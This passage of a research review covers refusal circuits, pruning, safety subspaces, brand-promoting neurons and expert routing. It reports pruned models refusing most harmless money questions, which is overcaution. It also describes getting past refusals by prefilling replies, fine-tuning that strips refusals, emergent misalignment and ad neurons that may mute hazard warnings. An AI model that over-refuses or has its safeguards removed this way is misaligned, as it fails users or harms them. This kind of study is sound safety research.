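Explaining why a request is harmful is close to writing a warning. Orgad and colleagues tested whether the pruned models could still do it:

| | Llama, before → after | Qwen 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to explain the harm | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |

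For the last two rows, the researchers supplied the start of the reply to get past the refusals. They conclude that the models can still reason about harm, but that refusals block access to this ability. This is a fair reading of the explanation scores, but ordinary users don't write the start of the model's reply, so in practice they would lose most of its explanations along with its harmful answers.

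Pruning also changed how the models answered harmless questions about money. Llama refused 70 per cent of these questions after pruning, up from 2 per cent before. The Qwen models still gave long answers to about 90 per cent of them, but the 14B model apologised first in 73 per cent of cases and the 32B model in 46 per cent. A developer who checked only standard benchmarks would miss these effects.

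### One set of weights for several harms

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether removing weights selected using one type of harmful request affected answers to another type. They excluded requests that belonged to both types. For example, when they selected weights using malware requests and tested them on privacy violations, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights selected for one type substantially reduced harmful answers of the other in almost every pair, including pairs as different as malware and hate speech.

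The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped, but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia questions. Some of that contrast may come from the procedure, which excludes weights that matter for harmless text before making the comparison. Even so, harmful answers are easier to separate from other text than from one another, so a developer couldn't use this method to remove a model's ability to write malware without also affecting its ability to write adult fiction.

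The sharing doesn't extend to every kind of bad behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Pruning the weights for harmful answers didn't reduce this effect, but pruning a different small set of weights before the fine-tuning did.

### Random weights, lower-ranked weights and factual knowledge

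As a control, the researchers pruned random weights that matched the selected ones in number and magnitude within each weight matrix. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. This control is easy to pass, because removing a few tens of thousands of random weights from a model with billions rarely has any effect. As a harder control, they pruned the weights that ranked just below the selected ones. This also reduced harmfulness, but by less, especially when they combined both ways of getting past refusals.

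The most informative control used the same method to target factual knowledge. Trivia accuracy and harmful answers fell roughly in proportion, so the method doesn't make every ability look separable. The researchers could therefore remove harmful answers with little damage to factual knowledge, but couldn't remove factual knowledge without also reducing harmful answers, so this isn't a double dissociation. The reason may be that detailed harmful instructions require facts.

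The pruned weights are few, but they are spread across many layers. Pruning weights in five to seven consecutive layers was enough to disable refusals. For harmful answers, the researchers found no consecutive quarter of Llama's layers where pruning worked as well as it did throughout the model. In the Qwen models, even half the layers weren't enough.

### Directions that serve only safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals, even when most or all of the new examples are harmless. Some proposed defences assume that safety occupies its own subspace of the weights, which would let developers block changes there and allow all others. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

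They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version, which developers have trained to be helpful and safe, and ranked the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on maths problems mixed with 20 per cent harmful examples and kept only the part of the new change that lay along chosen directions. The results for Qwen2.5 1.5B are typical:

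| Part of the change kept | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Half of the directions, random | 52% | 1.68 |
| Half of the directions, top-ranked | 55% | 1.80 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 |

The top-ranked directions preserved more of the improvement in maths than random ones did, but also more of the harm. They have a strong effect on whatever the model is learning, so they aren't specific to safety. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed these directions instead of keeping them, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together.

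The researchers also compared the changes made by each type of training, because a different set of directions might still be specific to safety. Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions, so their changes should overlap most if there is a safety subspace. Instead, the largest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and maths. For models trained only on safe answers, it was between the safety training and maths.

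The last test compared hidden states for maths problems with those for two collections of harmful prompts. Hidden states for the two harmful collections didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for maths. This is weaker evidence, because hidden states for two categories can vary along the same directions and still be distinguishable. The result doesn't rule out a harmfulness direction like those other researchers have used to steer models.

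### Why the two results can both be true

Orgad and colleagues studied the ability to write harmful answers, while Ponkshe and colleagues studied whether a model stays safe after further training. Their methods also favour different outcomes. Orgad's method excludes weights that matter for harmless text. Ponkshe's ranks directions by how much alignment training changed them. That training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so most of the largest changes probably have little to do with safety, and the method could easily miss a few tens of thousands of important weights among them.

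Safe behaviour could also depend on a few directions that other abilities use. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive a model's refusals and its answers to science questions are to small changes in its weights. On average, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49 per cent of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27 per cent for science answers. Refusals resemble one another more than science answers do, which may partly explain this concentration.

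In the same study, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from nearly zero to as much as 86 per cent. The late layers still showed signs of refusal, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode them. A few safety examples restored refusals. So a developer could easily damage safe behaviour by accident, even if the model still holds the information it needs to refuse.

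### Why some behaviours are compact

*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), a preprint from the security company Palo Alto Networks, proposes that a behaviour becomes compact when later training opposes an earlier tendency. A model that has only learned to continue text tends to comply with requests and agree with the user. Training it to refuse or to correct the user adds an opposing signal, which may come from a small number of neurons. Choosing a language needs no such signal, so it can remain spread across the attention heads.

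To find the neurons, the researchers compared each one's activity on a prompt and on an altered version of it. They multiplied the difference by how strongly the neuron pushes the first word of the answer towards one of two options, such as "Sorry" or "Sure". They then disabled the top 50 neurons for each of eight behaviours in Qwen3 4B:

| Behaviour | Does training oppose an earlier tendency? | Change in first-word preference |
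|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Yes | −64% |
| Correcting a user's false claim | Yes | −80% |
| Language choice, factual recall, step-by-step reasoning, maths, tool use, code | No | 0% |

Only two behaviours support this striking pattern, and the labels are open to dispute. The paper's table lists tool use as unopposed, but according to the text, training does oppose the earlier tendency there, though the behaviour runs through attention. A test based on the first word also suits a choice between refusing and complying better than it suits maths or a long warning.

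Liu and colleagues also calculated how much the last layer contributes to the preference relative to the hidden state that enters it. Across 13 models, this ratio explained 81 per cent of the variation in the effect of disabling the refusal neurons. Some models were clear exceptions. Disabling the neurons had the same effect in Llama 3.2 3B as in Gemma 3 4B, although their ratios were 0.62 and 0.20, and it had no effect in Gemma 2 9B. A good fit doesn't confirm the explanation, because the ratio measures where the signal is and not whether training opposed anything.

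The 50 refusal neurons seem mainly to control how the model refuses. When Liu and colleagues disabled them, the form of the reply changed for 80 per cent of 520 harmful requests, but only three replies were harmful. In 57 per cent of cases, the model replaced its standard refusal with a warning, for instance that the act was illegal. These warnings persisted even with 500 neurons disabled. This is stronger evidence that warnings can survive the loss of ordinary refusals than Khindkar and Povarova's handful of outputs. However, in a smaller test, Liu and colleagues counted 12 of 14 refusals as having turned into compliance, so the result depends heavily on how they classify replies.

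Even a small set of neurons may contribute to more than one behaviour. When a user challenged its correct answers, Qwen3.5 2B abandoned them on 37 per cent of 30 questions, and disabling 20 neurons stopped this. But disabling ten of the neurons identified for this behaviour also stopped the model from correcting false claims, which it had previously done for about half of 200 prompts.

Orgad and colleagues' results only partly fit Liu and colleagues' explanation. Orgad's team pruned OLMo 3 7B at each stage of its training, allowing a loss of up to 10 points in trivia accuracy. With refusals disabled, pruning reduced harmfulness by 39 per cent after the model had learned from example answers, and by 94 per cent after it had also learned to prefer better answers to worse ones. Training against harmful answers may therefore make them easier to remove, though Orgad's team say that only a controlled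 experiment could separate this from the effect of more training in general. But Liu and colleagues' explanation predicts that refusal, the opposing behaviour, becomes compact, whereas the pruned weights are those behind the harmful answers that training opposes.

### Changing only the refusal circuit

A developer can also strengthen refusals instead of removing harmful answers. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-∆⊖ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, did this for five categories of request (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content) in six Llama and Gemma models:

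1. They compared harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic and used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to rank parts of the MLP blocks. The top-ranked parts in each layer formed the circuit, typically less than 5 per cent of the model's weights.
2. They trained two copies of the model on the harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, and allowed only the circuit's weights to change.
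3. They added the difference between the copies to the original model:

new weights = original weights + strength × (refusing copy − complying copy)

The table gives averages over the 30 combinations of model and category, calculated from the paper's results.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 1% |
| Steering on every prompt | 73% | 43% |
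| Steering only on prompts that seem harmful | 60% | 10% |
| Weight change without a circuit | 64% | 14% |
| Weight change within the circuit | 62% | 4% |

Changing only the circuit kept nearly all of the gain in refusals and avoided most of the mistaken refusals. The edited models refused most requests about crime and hate, many of which the original models already refused. The refusal rate for legal requests rose to only 24 to 53 per cent.

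Scores for general ability usually fell by a point or two, but the edit for crime reduced Llama 3.2 3B's score on a broad knowledge test from 61.7 to 55.7 per cent. Combining the edits for health and sexual content weakened both. Kasliwal and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

The edits also affected other categories. On a separate benchmark, the edit for crime raised Gemma 3 4B's refusals of legal requests from 20 to 80 per cent. A model might properly refuse the requests in this benchmark, so the increase could be an improvement. But the researchers measured mistaken refusals on general harmless prompts, which may not show whether the model now also refuses ordinary legal questions. This is a concern because the pruned Llama refused to give financial advice.

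### Whether the best place to edit is where the circuit is

Hase and colleagues (2023) found that locating a fact in a model did not predict where editing it would work best. Kasliwal and colleagues' results suggest something similar for refusals. As a check, Kasliwal and colleagues made the same kind of edit to the lowest-ranked parts of the model. The table shows how often Gemma 3 4B refused harmful requests, with refusals of harmless requests in brackets.

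| Category | Original | Top-ranked parts edited | Lowest-ranked parts edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 35% (0%) | 88% (1%) | 91% (13%) |
| Hate | 65% (0%) | 86% (1%) | 89% (2%) |
| Health | 5% (0%) | 47% (1%) | 83% (36%) |
| Legal | 1% (0%) | 24% (3%) | 82% (38%) |
| Sexual | 8% (0%) | 94% (5%) | 85% (15%) |

In four of the five categories, editing the lowest-ranked parts made the model refuse more harmful requests than editing the located circuit did. But editing the located circuit was more selective, because the model then refused far fewer harmless requests. The exception was the hate category, where the two edits were almost equally selective.

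In Llama 3.2 3B, the same check, editing the lowest-ranked parts, raised refusals for crime from 25 to 91 per cent, while editing the located circuit raised them to 80 per cent. The check also made the model refuse 24 per cent of harmless requests. Kasliwal and colleagues write that it failed to produce refusals in this model, which is roughly true of health, legal and sexual content but not of crime.

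Some of the difference in selectivity may come from the strength of the edits rather than their location. A weaker edit to the lowest-ranked parts might have caused fewer mistaken refusals. A fairer test would adjust the strengths until both edits led the model to refuse the same number of harmful requests, then compare the number of mistaken refusals. Without such a test, a developer who has located a circuit for warnings can't assume that it is the best place to change them.

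## Promotional text and brand recommendations

Most of what researchers know about how language models process commercial text internally comes from proposals for putting advertisements into chatbots' answers. One team made models mention a brand more often by amplifying a few hundred neurons, but this doesn't show that each brand has its own circuit. No published study seems to compare the circuits for warnings with those for sales copy, although existing methods would allow it.

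An intervention that makes a brand's name appear more often could be acting on the topic of the text (as in a history of Nike), the model's preference for the brand (as when it recommends Nike over Brooks), or a promotional style. Style is separate from preference because a model can recommend a shoe in one dry sentence, or write an enthusiastic advertisement for a shoe it would never recommend.

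### Neurons that promote one brand

Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, propose that advertisers bid for neurons. The more an airline pays, the more of its MLP neurons the platform amplifies while the model writes. To find these neurons, the researchers wrote several unfinished sentences for each brand, such as "For a reliable flight on a major US carrier, I would book" for Delta. They used integrated gradients, the gradient-averaging method from the circuit searches, to estimate each neuron's effect on the probability of the whole brand name. They then subtracted its effect on competing brands:

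brand score = average effect on the brand's name − average effect on competitors' names

Suppose one neuron has an effect of 0.5 on "Delta" and 0.4 on the names of other airlines, while another has an effect of 0.3 on "Delta" and none on the other names. Subtracting the second effect from the first gives scores of 0.1 and 0.3, so the second neuron ranks higher even though the first has a larger effect on "Delta". The first neuron probably helps the model name any airline.

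When several brands compete for the same answer, a further filter takes a neuron's score for one brand and subtracts the average absolute value of its scores for the others. A neuron with a score of 0.3 for Delta and −0.2 for United ends up with 0.1 for Delta. The filter therefore penalises neurons that favour Delta at United's expense, although we would expect these neurons to encode a preference between the two.

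The researchers doubled the activity of the top-ranked neurons at each new token and counted how often the brands appeared in the answers. They tested 100 pairs of brands in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, with up to 800 neurons per brand. Amplifying more of a brand's own neurons increased its mentions, while amplifying its rival's had much less effect on them. In one example, a user wanted to donate after a humanitarian crisis. Amplifying 200 neurons for the Red Cross added details and a link to its website, and amplifying 700 moved the Red Cross much closer to the start of the answer.

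Multiplying the neurons' activity by 1.5 or less had little effect, while tripling it often made the model repeat the brand names over and over. Yun and colleagues don't report how answer quality changes with the number of neurons amplified. But when they set prices with more weight on relevance and coherence, as judged by a language model, users' scores rose and revenue fell. This suggests that heavier advertising tends to make the answers worse.

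### How separate the brands are

Yun and colleagues claim that competing brands occupy approximately perpendicular subspaces, but they report neither the angles between these subspaces nor how many neurons the brands share. If each neuron counts as one dimension, any two sets with no neurons in common are perpendicular by definition. A more informative test would compare what the two sets write to the hidden state.

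Choosing neurons by contrast also produces some of the separation. Suppose Delta and United each depend on 1,000 neurons and share 900 of them, an overlap of 0.82 (900 of 1,100 distinct neurons). If the shared neurons help both airlines equally, they score close to zero after the subtraction, and the top 100 for each airline are the 100 it doesn't share. The two lists would not overlap, even though the airlines depend on mostly the same neurons. A fair measurement of overlap would rank each brand's neurons without the subtraction.

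The researchers amplified the neurons but never disabled them, so we don't know whether the model needs them to recommend the brand. They also don't describe any comparison with random neurons. They averaged the results over all pairs and rescaled each brand's largest increase to 1, so we can't tell whether some pairs interfered much more than others or how large the effects were.

### Several brands at once

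Amplifying neurons for several brands increases a layer's overall activity, which can lead to unstable or repetitive text. Yun and colleagues therefore treat the activity of all the neurons in an MLP block as one vector and shrink it back to its original length. This keeps the text stable, but it can make the brands interfere with each other even if they share no neurons.

Suppose the vector has a squared length of 100, and the neurons for Delta and for United contribute 20 each. Doubling a neuron's activity multiplies its contribution by four.

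| Neurons doubled | New squared length | Shrinking factor | Delta's neurons | All unamplified neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta's | 80 + 80 = 160 | √(100 ÷ 160) = 0.79 | 1.58 × normal | 0.79 × normal |
| Delta's and United's | 60 + 80 + 80 = 220 | √(100 ÷ 220) = 0.67 | 1.35 × normal | 0.67 × normal |

Adding United reduces the boost for Delta from 58 to 35 per cent. It also weakens every unamplified neuron in the block by a third, including any that the model uses to describe a product's dangers. The real effect is probably milder, since a few hundred neurons spread over many layers would usually contribute less than this. Brands also compete for space in a short list of recommendations.

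### Steering a topic, and steering from outside

*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how an advertiser could influence what a model mentions, rather than how strongly the text promotes it. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B what to buy for a film night with eight guests and strengthened two SAE features, one for ice cream and one for lemon. Both became more prominent in the answers, and very high settings made the text less coherent. The example is only an illustration because it used a single question.

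*AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives product categories their own steering modules. These modules are small networks outside the language model, not category circuits within it. Once Qwen3 8B has produced the first two tokens of a sponsored name by itself, a module reads the last layer's hidden state and sets how much to raise the probability of the tokens that would complete the name. The module changes only next-token probabilities, although the paper describes this as steering hidden representations. A separate text-matching model chooses the category.

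The table shows the average of six ratings by a language model, on a scale from 0 to 90.

| Category modules | Humanities questions | General chat | Product searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one general module) | 82.0 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| 5 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 39 | 77.0 | 72.9 | 76.1 |
| 127 | 75.5 | 72.8 | 77.5 |

Specialised modules slightly improved results on product searches and worsened them on humanities questions. Some of this may be noise, since seven modules scored only 74.2 on product searches, less than the general module alone. Even a clear advantage would show only that different products call for different ways of completing a mention, not whether Qwen handles laptops and food supplements with different parts.

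### Where brand preferences come from

Language models often name one brand but prefer another. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to recommend some and pick one. For running shoes, the models most often named Nike but most often picked Brooks. The most commonly named brand differed from the most commonly picked one in 26 categories. The brand a model usually named was among its recommendations 83 per cent of the time, but was its pick only 31 per cent of the time.

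To find out when this preference forms, Parikh used three open models with published versions from each stage of training. After learning to continue text, these models learn from example answers, and then from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (direct preference optimization, or DPO). He gave every version the same lists and measured how likely it was to pick the commonly picked brand over the commonly named one.

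| Model | Before fine-tuning | After example answers | Change during DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

The models can't have learned much of this from examples about brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers used to train OLMo 3, Parikh found only three in which the better answer to a request for a recommendation named the commonly picked brand. DPO also changed choices that had nothing to do with brands. When OLMo 3 7B was asked to choose a sauce, DPO raised the probability that it answered pesto from 27 to 67 per cent. The models may have learned a general idea of what makes a good choice, which affects the brands they pick. If so, a developer might not find a separate preference for Brooks to disable.

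Caution is warranted because the three models come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. In OLMo 3 7B, the picks in generated answers also changed mainly at a later training stage than the probabilities did. Knowing the training stage doesn't show where in the network the change occurred. DPO might have changed a few neurons or many, and Parikh measured answers and probabilities rather than circuits.

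*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that models chose well-known brands almost every time when the products were otherwise identical, but that this dominance disappeared when the products differed in quality. An experiment on brand preference therefore needs identical product descriptions. Even then, it wouldn't isolate the effect of a familiar name, because the model also associates the name with everything it has learned about the company.

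### The promotional manner

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, had language models insert advertisements into existing answers in four styles, each either open or hidden and either factual or emotional. They kept the product, its claimed qualities, the question and the rest of the answer the same, so the style varied separately from the topic.

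A simple classifier based on individual words found 91 per cent of advertisements similar to those it was trained on, but only 43 per cent of the hidden, factual ones written by newer models. The detection rate of the best classifier, a small transformer that labels each token, fell only from 99.8 to 98.9 per cent. Stock phrases are evidently not the only sign of an advertisement, although the better classifier may partly be detecting the inserted product rather than the style of writing. These classifiers analyse finished text, so their results don't show how the model that wrote it works.

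There is less evidence from inside the models. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses linear probes on hidden states to detect rhetorical strategies in conversations, which tests only whether a persuasive style can be decoded. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) provides causal evidence, tracing the effect of persuasive input to a few attention heads that redirect their attention. But it studies a model reading persuasive text, and writing such text may involve other parts of the model.

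Heineking and colleagues also point out that emotional advertising can appeal to fear, as insurance advertisements do. A circuit that responds to frightening content could therefore be active for both warnings and sales pitches.

### An experiment on warnings and sales copy

A renewed search of preprints turned up no study that compares the circuits for safety-relevant and promotional text, though it didn't cover journals or companies' internal work. Such a study could ask a model to complete a line on the box of an electric heater:

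| Category | Prompt with a cue word | Prompt without one | Line to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The maker printed this warning on the box: | After three customer injuries, the maker printed on the box: | On winter nights, this heater can scorch your curtains. |
| Sales | The maker printed this slogan on the box: | After three disappointing winters, the maker printed on the box: | On winter nights, this heater can transform your bedroom. |
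| Description | The maker printed this description on the box: | After three packaging changes, the maker printed on the box: | On winter nights, this heater can heat your bedroom. |

Each line has nine words, and the researchers would also have to match the number of tokens. They could score a whole line by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, as Yun and colleagues did for brand names.

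Patching warnings directly against sales lines would identify only one set of components, so the researchers use the neutral descriptions as a baseline. They can then find one circuit that distinguishes warnings from descriptions and another that distinguishes sales lines from descriptions. As with the kinds of refusal, each circuit needs its own controls.

Warnings also tend to have a more negative tone than sales lines. To separate purpose from tone, the researchers should add frightening sales lines ("Without this heater, winter nights can ruin your sleep") and reassuring safety advice ("Kept a metre from curtains, this heater is safe").

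The experiment would then have four steps:

1. Write several hundred sets of lines about many products. Keep those whose purpose people can identify without seeing the prompts, and set half aside for testing.
2. Extract at least three circuits for each category from different samples, once with attention heads and once with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject, so a neuron circuit may be small enough to inspect.
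3. Run each circuit on the other category, then disable each circuit and a random set of the same size, and measure the effect on all the kinds of line.
4. Let the model write full product pages with each circuit disabled, and have people count the correct hazards and the unsupported sales claims.

The last step matters because a model could lose its preference for a nine-word warning and still write a good paragraph about safety.

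### What each explanation predicts

The model might have separate circuits for the two purposes, or one circuit that classifies something as good or bad. The circuits might also look separate only because they respond to words such as "warning" and "slogan".

| Test | Separate circuits | One shared evaluative circuit | Cue-word detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between warnings and sales lines | Well below the overlap between repeated searches | About the same as between repeated searches | Low with cue words, much higher without |
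| Disabling the warning circuit | Harms warnings only | Harms both | Harms warnings only if the prompt says "warning" |
| Disabling the sales circuit | Harms sales lines only | Harms both | Harms sales lines only if the prompt says "slogan" |
| A frightening sales line | Depends on the sales circuit | Has the same effect on the circuit as a warning | Depends on the circuit for the word in the prompt |

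A prompt with conflicting signals would be another check. In a prompt where the maker prints a "slogan" after three customers are injured, a circuit for warnings should still be active, but a detector of the word "warning" should not.

Promotional text and brand recommendations seem most likely to share a circuit of attention heads, because models use largely the same heads to judge cruelty and bad manners. The neurons or directions could still differ.

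### What a separation would allow

Suppose that disabling the sales circuit removed 60 per cent of the unsupported sales claims from product pages, but removed no more of the correct hazard warnings than disabling random parts of the model did. A company could then make a shopping assistant less pushy without weakening its warnings. But if the circuit only detected the word "slogan", disabling it would tone down advertising that the user had asked for and leave a sales pitch in an ordinary answer unchanged.

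Companies that sell advertising in chatbots would need a similar test. Yun and colleagues rated answers for relevance and coherence, but they didn't check whether a model still mentions a product's dangers while promoting the brand. A tester could ask about the safety of a particular heater, amplify 0, 400 and 800 of the brand's neurons, and count the hazards mentioned in each answer.

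## Models that send tokens along different paths

In most of the models discussed so far, every token passes through the same MLP blocks. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller MLP blocks in each layer, called experts, and a small network called the router sends each token to a few of them. Researchers can record which experts each token goes to, without patching anything, and see whether warnings and sales pitches go to different ones.

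The evidence suggests that models use many of the same experts for different subjects, but different neurons inside them. Four studies from 2026 do not establish whether disabling one category's experts would harm performance on that category without harming performance on the others.

### One routing step

Suppose a layer has four experts and the router picks two for each token. For the word "curtains" in a warning, it computes a score for each expert from the hidden state and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

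share = e^score ÷ sum of e^score over all the experts

| Expert | Score | Share | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 64% | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 24% | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 9% | 0 |
| D | −1 | 3% | 0 |

The router keeps A and B and, in many models, rescales their shares to add up to 1. The layer then adds 0.73 × A's output + 0.27 × B's output to the hidden state. If A's output moves the hidden state by 2 along a direction for danger and B's moves it by −1, the total change along that direction is 0.73 × 2 − 0.27 × 1 = 1.19. Experts C and D don't run, which saves computation.

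The router chooses only among experts, so two categories whose tokens go to completely different experts would still share every attention head. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also have shared experts that process every token.

A router computes its scores from the hidden state, much as a probe does, so if two categories take different paths, they are at least decodable from that state. Unlike a probe, the router also determines which experts run, but its choice doesn't show that a category needs those experts.

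### Experts in use for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the experts that three models use for different subjects in *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026). The models were OLMoE (64 experts per layer, eight used per token), Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 per layer, eight per token) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 per layer, six per token, plus two shared experts). They sorted the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, into nine domains, such as mathematics or business and law. For each domain, they took the experts with the highest average routing weight, selecting as many as the model picks per token.

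In all three models, the sets of experts for two domains overlapped by about 0.87 on average. For sets of eight, this means two domains shared seven or eight experts, while two sets chosen at random from 64 experts would share about one.

Wang and colleagues also identified a "standing committee" in each layer, made up of one to five experts that rank consistently high in nearly every domain. They write that the committee receives most of the routing weight, but in OLMoE its share ranges from about 15 to 44 per cent. Words such as "which" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members, while chemical symbols and medical terms went to many different experts. They conclude that the committee handles reasoning and grammar and that other experts supply specialist knowledge. This goes beyond the evidence, because an expert that processes "which" isn't necessarily doing any reasoning.

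The overlap may also depend on which token they measured. By default, they read the router at the last token of each question, where the model is about to pick an answer whatever the subject. In OLMoE, only about 12 to 20 per cent of a layer's experts received any notable weight across all the questions, compared with the 12.5 per cent that a single token uses. Training usually encourages a router to spread its tokens over all the experts, so we wouldn't expect such concentration across whole texts.

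Small committees also appeared in DeepSeek-V2-Lite when it was tested on web text in ten languages, but mostly with different members. According to the published lists, the committees for web text and exam questions share no experts in six of 14 layers and only one in each of the other eight. Membership also depends on the number of experts used per token. When the researchers reduced that number from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39 per cent of the original members remained. A small dominant group therefore seems common, but its members aren't the same for every kind of text.

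### Experts with narrow jobs

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reached almost the opposite conclusion, partly from the same models. They studied every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it changed the hidden state most, and a language model described the expert's function in one sentence. A second language model then used that description to distinguish passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were active.

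Most descriptions reached an F1 score above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes chemical word endings such as "-amine". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to text about Iran's administrative geography. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow operations, often within one domain, rather than covering whole domains such as biology.

These descriptions probably leave out much of what the experts do. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128 experts per token, so an average expert processes one token in 16, and very little text is about Iranian counties. Unless the router rarely selects this expert, it must usually be processing text about other subjects.

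The researchers also tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written to fit their descriptions. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", one expert should be active at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases the expert ranked first or among the top eight in its layer for its contribution to the expected word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any selected expert that makes a positive contribution ranks in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time, less often than the 87.5 per cent expected from random selection. The stronger evidence is that the router consistently selected the expert for its own sentences.

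Herbst and colleagues' last argument concerns the words that experts promote. They divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far each expert's output departed from the layer's average. Experts in late layers looked much more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10, which they take as evidence of narrow tasks. However, finer groups tend to raise this measure for any expert. For example, an expert that promotes only plural nouns looks specialised only when singular and plural nouns are in separate groups.

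### Neurons inside the experts

An expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, so two domains could share an expert but use different parts of it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested this in six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used nine collections of text: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as free text and as multiple-choice questions, plus computer code. They scored every neuron on each collection:

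importance = √(sum over tokens of (routing weight × activity)²) × size of the neuron's output weights

A neuron scores zero for a token if the router doesn't select its expert. The researchers kept the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer for each collection and compared these sets between collections. They also compared the sets from two halves of the same collection to see how stable each set was. The table shows the share of one set that also appears in the other, first for all tokens and then only for tokens that occur in every collection.

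| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection, all tokens | 66% | 74% |
| Different collections, all tokens | 16% | 24% |
| Same collection, common tokens | 72% | 86% |
| Different collections, common tokens | 29% | 48% |

Across the six models, the overlap was 58 to 74 per cent within a collection and 15 to 24 per cent between collections. Random sets would share about 6 per cent.

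Differences in vocabulary only partly explain why mathematics and medicine use different neurons (last two rows). When Zhou and colleagues counted only the common tokens, different collections shared more neurons, but 74 to 91 per cent of the gap remained. The same token therefore activates different neurons in different kinds of text.

This test covers only six to 11 distinct tokens, which make up 9 to 16 per cent of the text. It also doesn't fully rule out vocabulary as an explanation. Attention heads bring information from earlier words into the hidden state of a common token, so a comma in a medical text may activate certain neurons because "insulin" came before it.

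The selection of different experts explains only part of the difference between collections. If the neurons in each expert ranked in the same order for every collection, the overlap between collections in Qwen3-30B-A3B could have been as high as 29 per cent, but it was 16 per cent. Collections that use the same expert must therefore often rely on different neurons within it.

A collection's top neurons depend on its format as well as its subject. Free-text and multiple-choice collections on the same subject shared only 35 per cent of their top neurons, averaged over four cut-offs, compared with over 60 per cent for two halves of one collection.

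### Measures and facts

OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B appear in all three studies, so different models can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The measures differ much more:

| | Wang and colleagues | Herbst and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Expert | Expert | Neuron |
| Where they looked | Last token of exam questions | Passages where the expert has most effect | All tokens |
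| Categories | Nine exam domains | Descriptions written afterwards | Nine collections |

All three could be true of the same expert. An expert that closes brackets would be active in mathematics, chemistry and economics, so it would count as shared between domains even though its function is narrow. It could also use partly different neurons in each subject.

The studies may disagree about how much the choice of experts changes with the subject. For each collection, Zhou and colleagues identified the experts with an unusually large share of the neurons that mattered only to that collection. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these were about 16 per cent of the experts. They received 40 per cent of the routing choices on new texts from that collection, but only 14 per cent on other collections. This is hard to reconcile with the near-identical sets of experts that Wang and colleagues found in the same model.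 In an older model, Qwen1.5-MoE, the two shares were much closer, at 27 and 23 per cent.

The collections differ in language and format as well as subject, which may explain some of the conflict. Measuring the routing at every token of the exam questions, instead of only the last, would show how much of the remaining conflict comes from which tokens were measured.

### Choosing the order of the layers

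Even in a mixture-of-experts model, a token passes through the layers in a fixed order. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its main models have 360 million parameters, with four fixed layers at the start and four at the end. Between these, a router picks one layer from a shared library at each of 16 steps. It can pick the same layer several times or not at all.

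The router selects a path for each window of up to 128 tokens rather than for each token, because neighbouring tokens would otherwise pass through incompatible attention heads. It bases each choice on the average hidden state of earlier windows, so it never depends on text the model hasn't written yet. The window boundaries shift by 64 tokens between steps, which lets information spread through the text.

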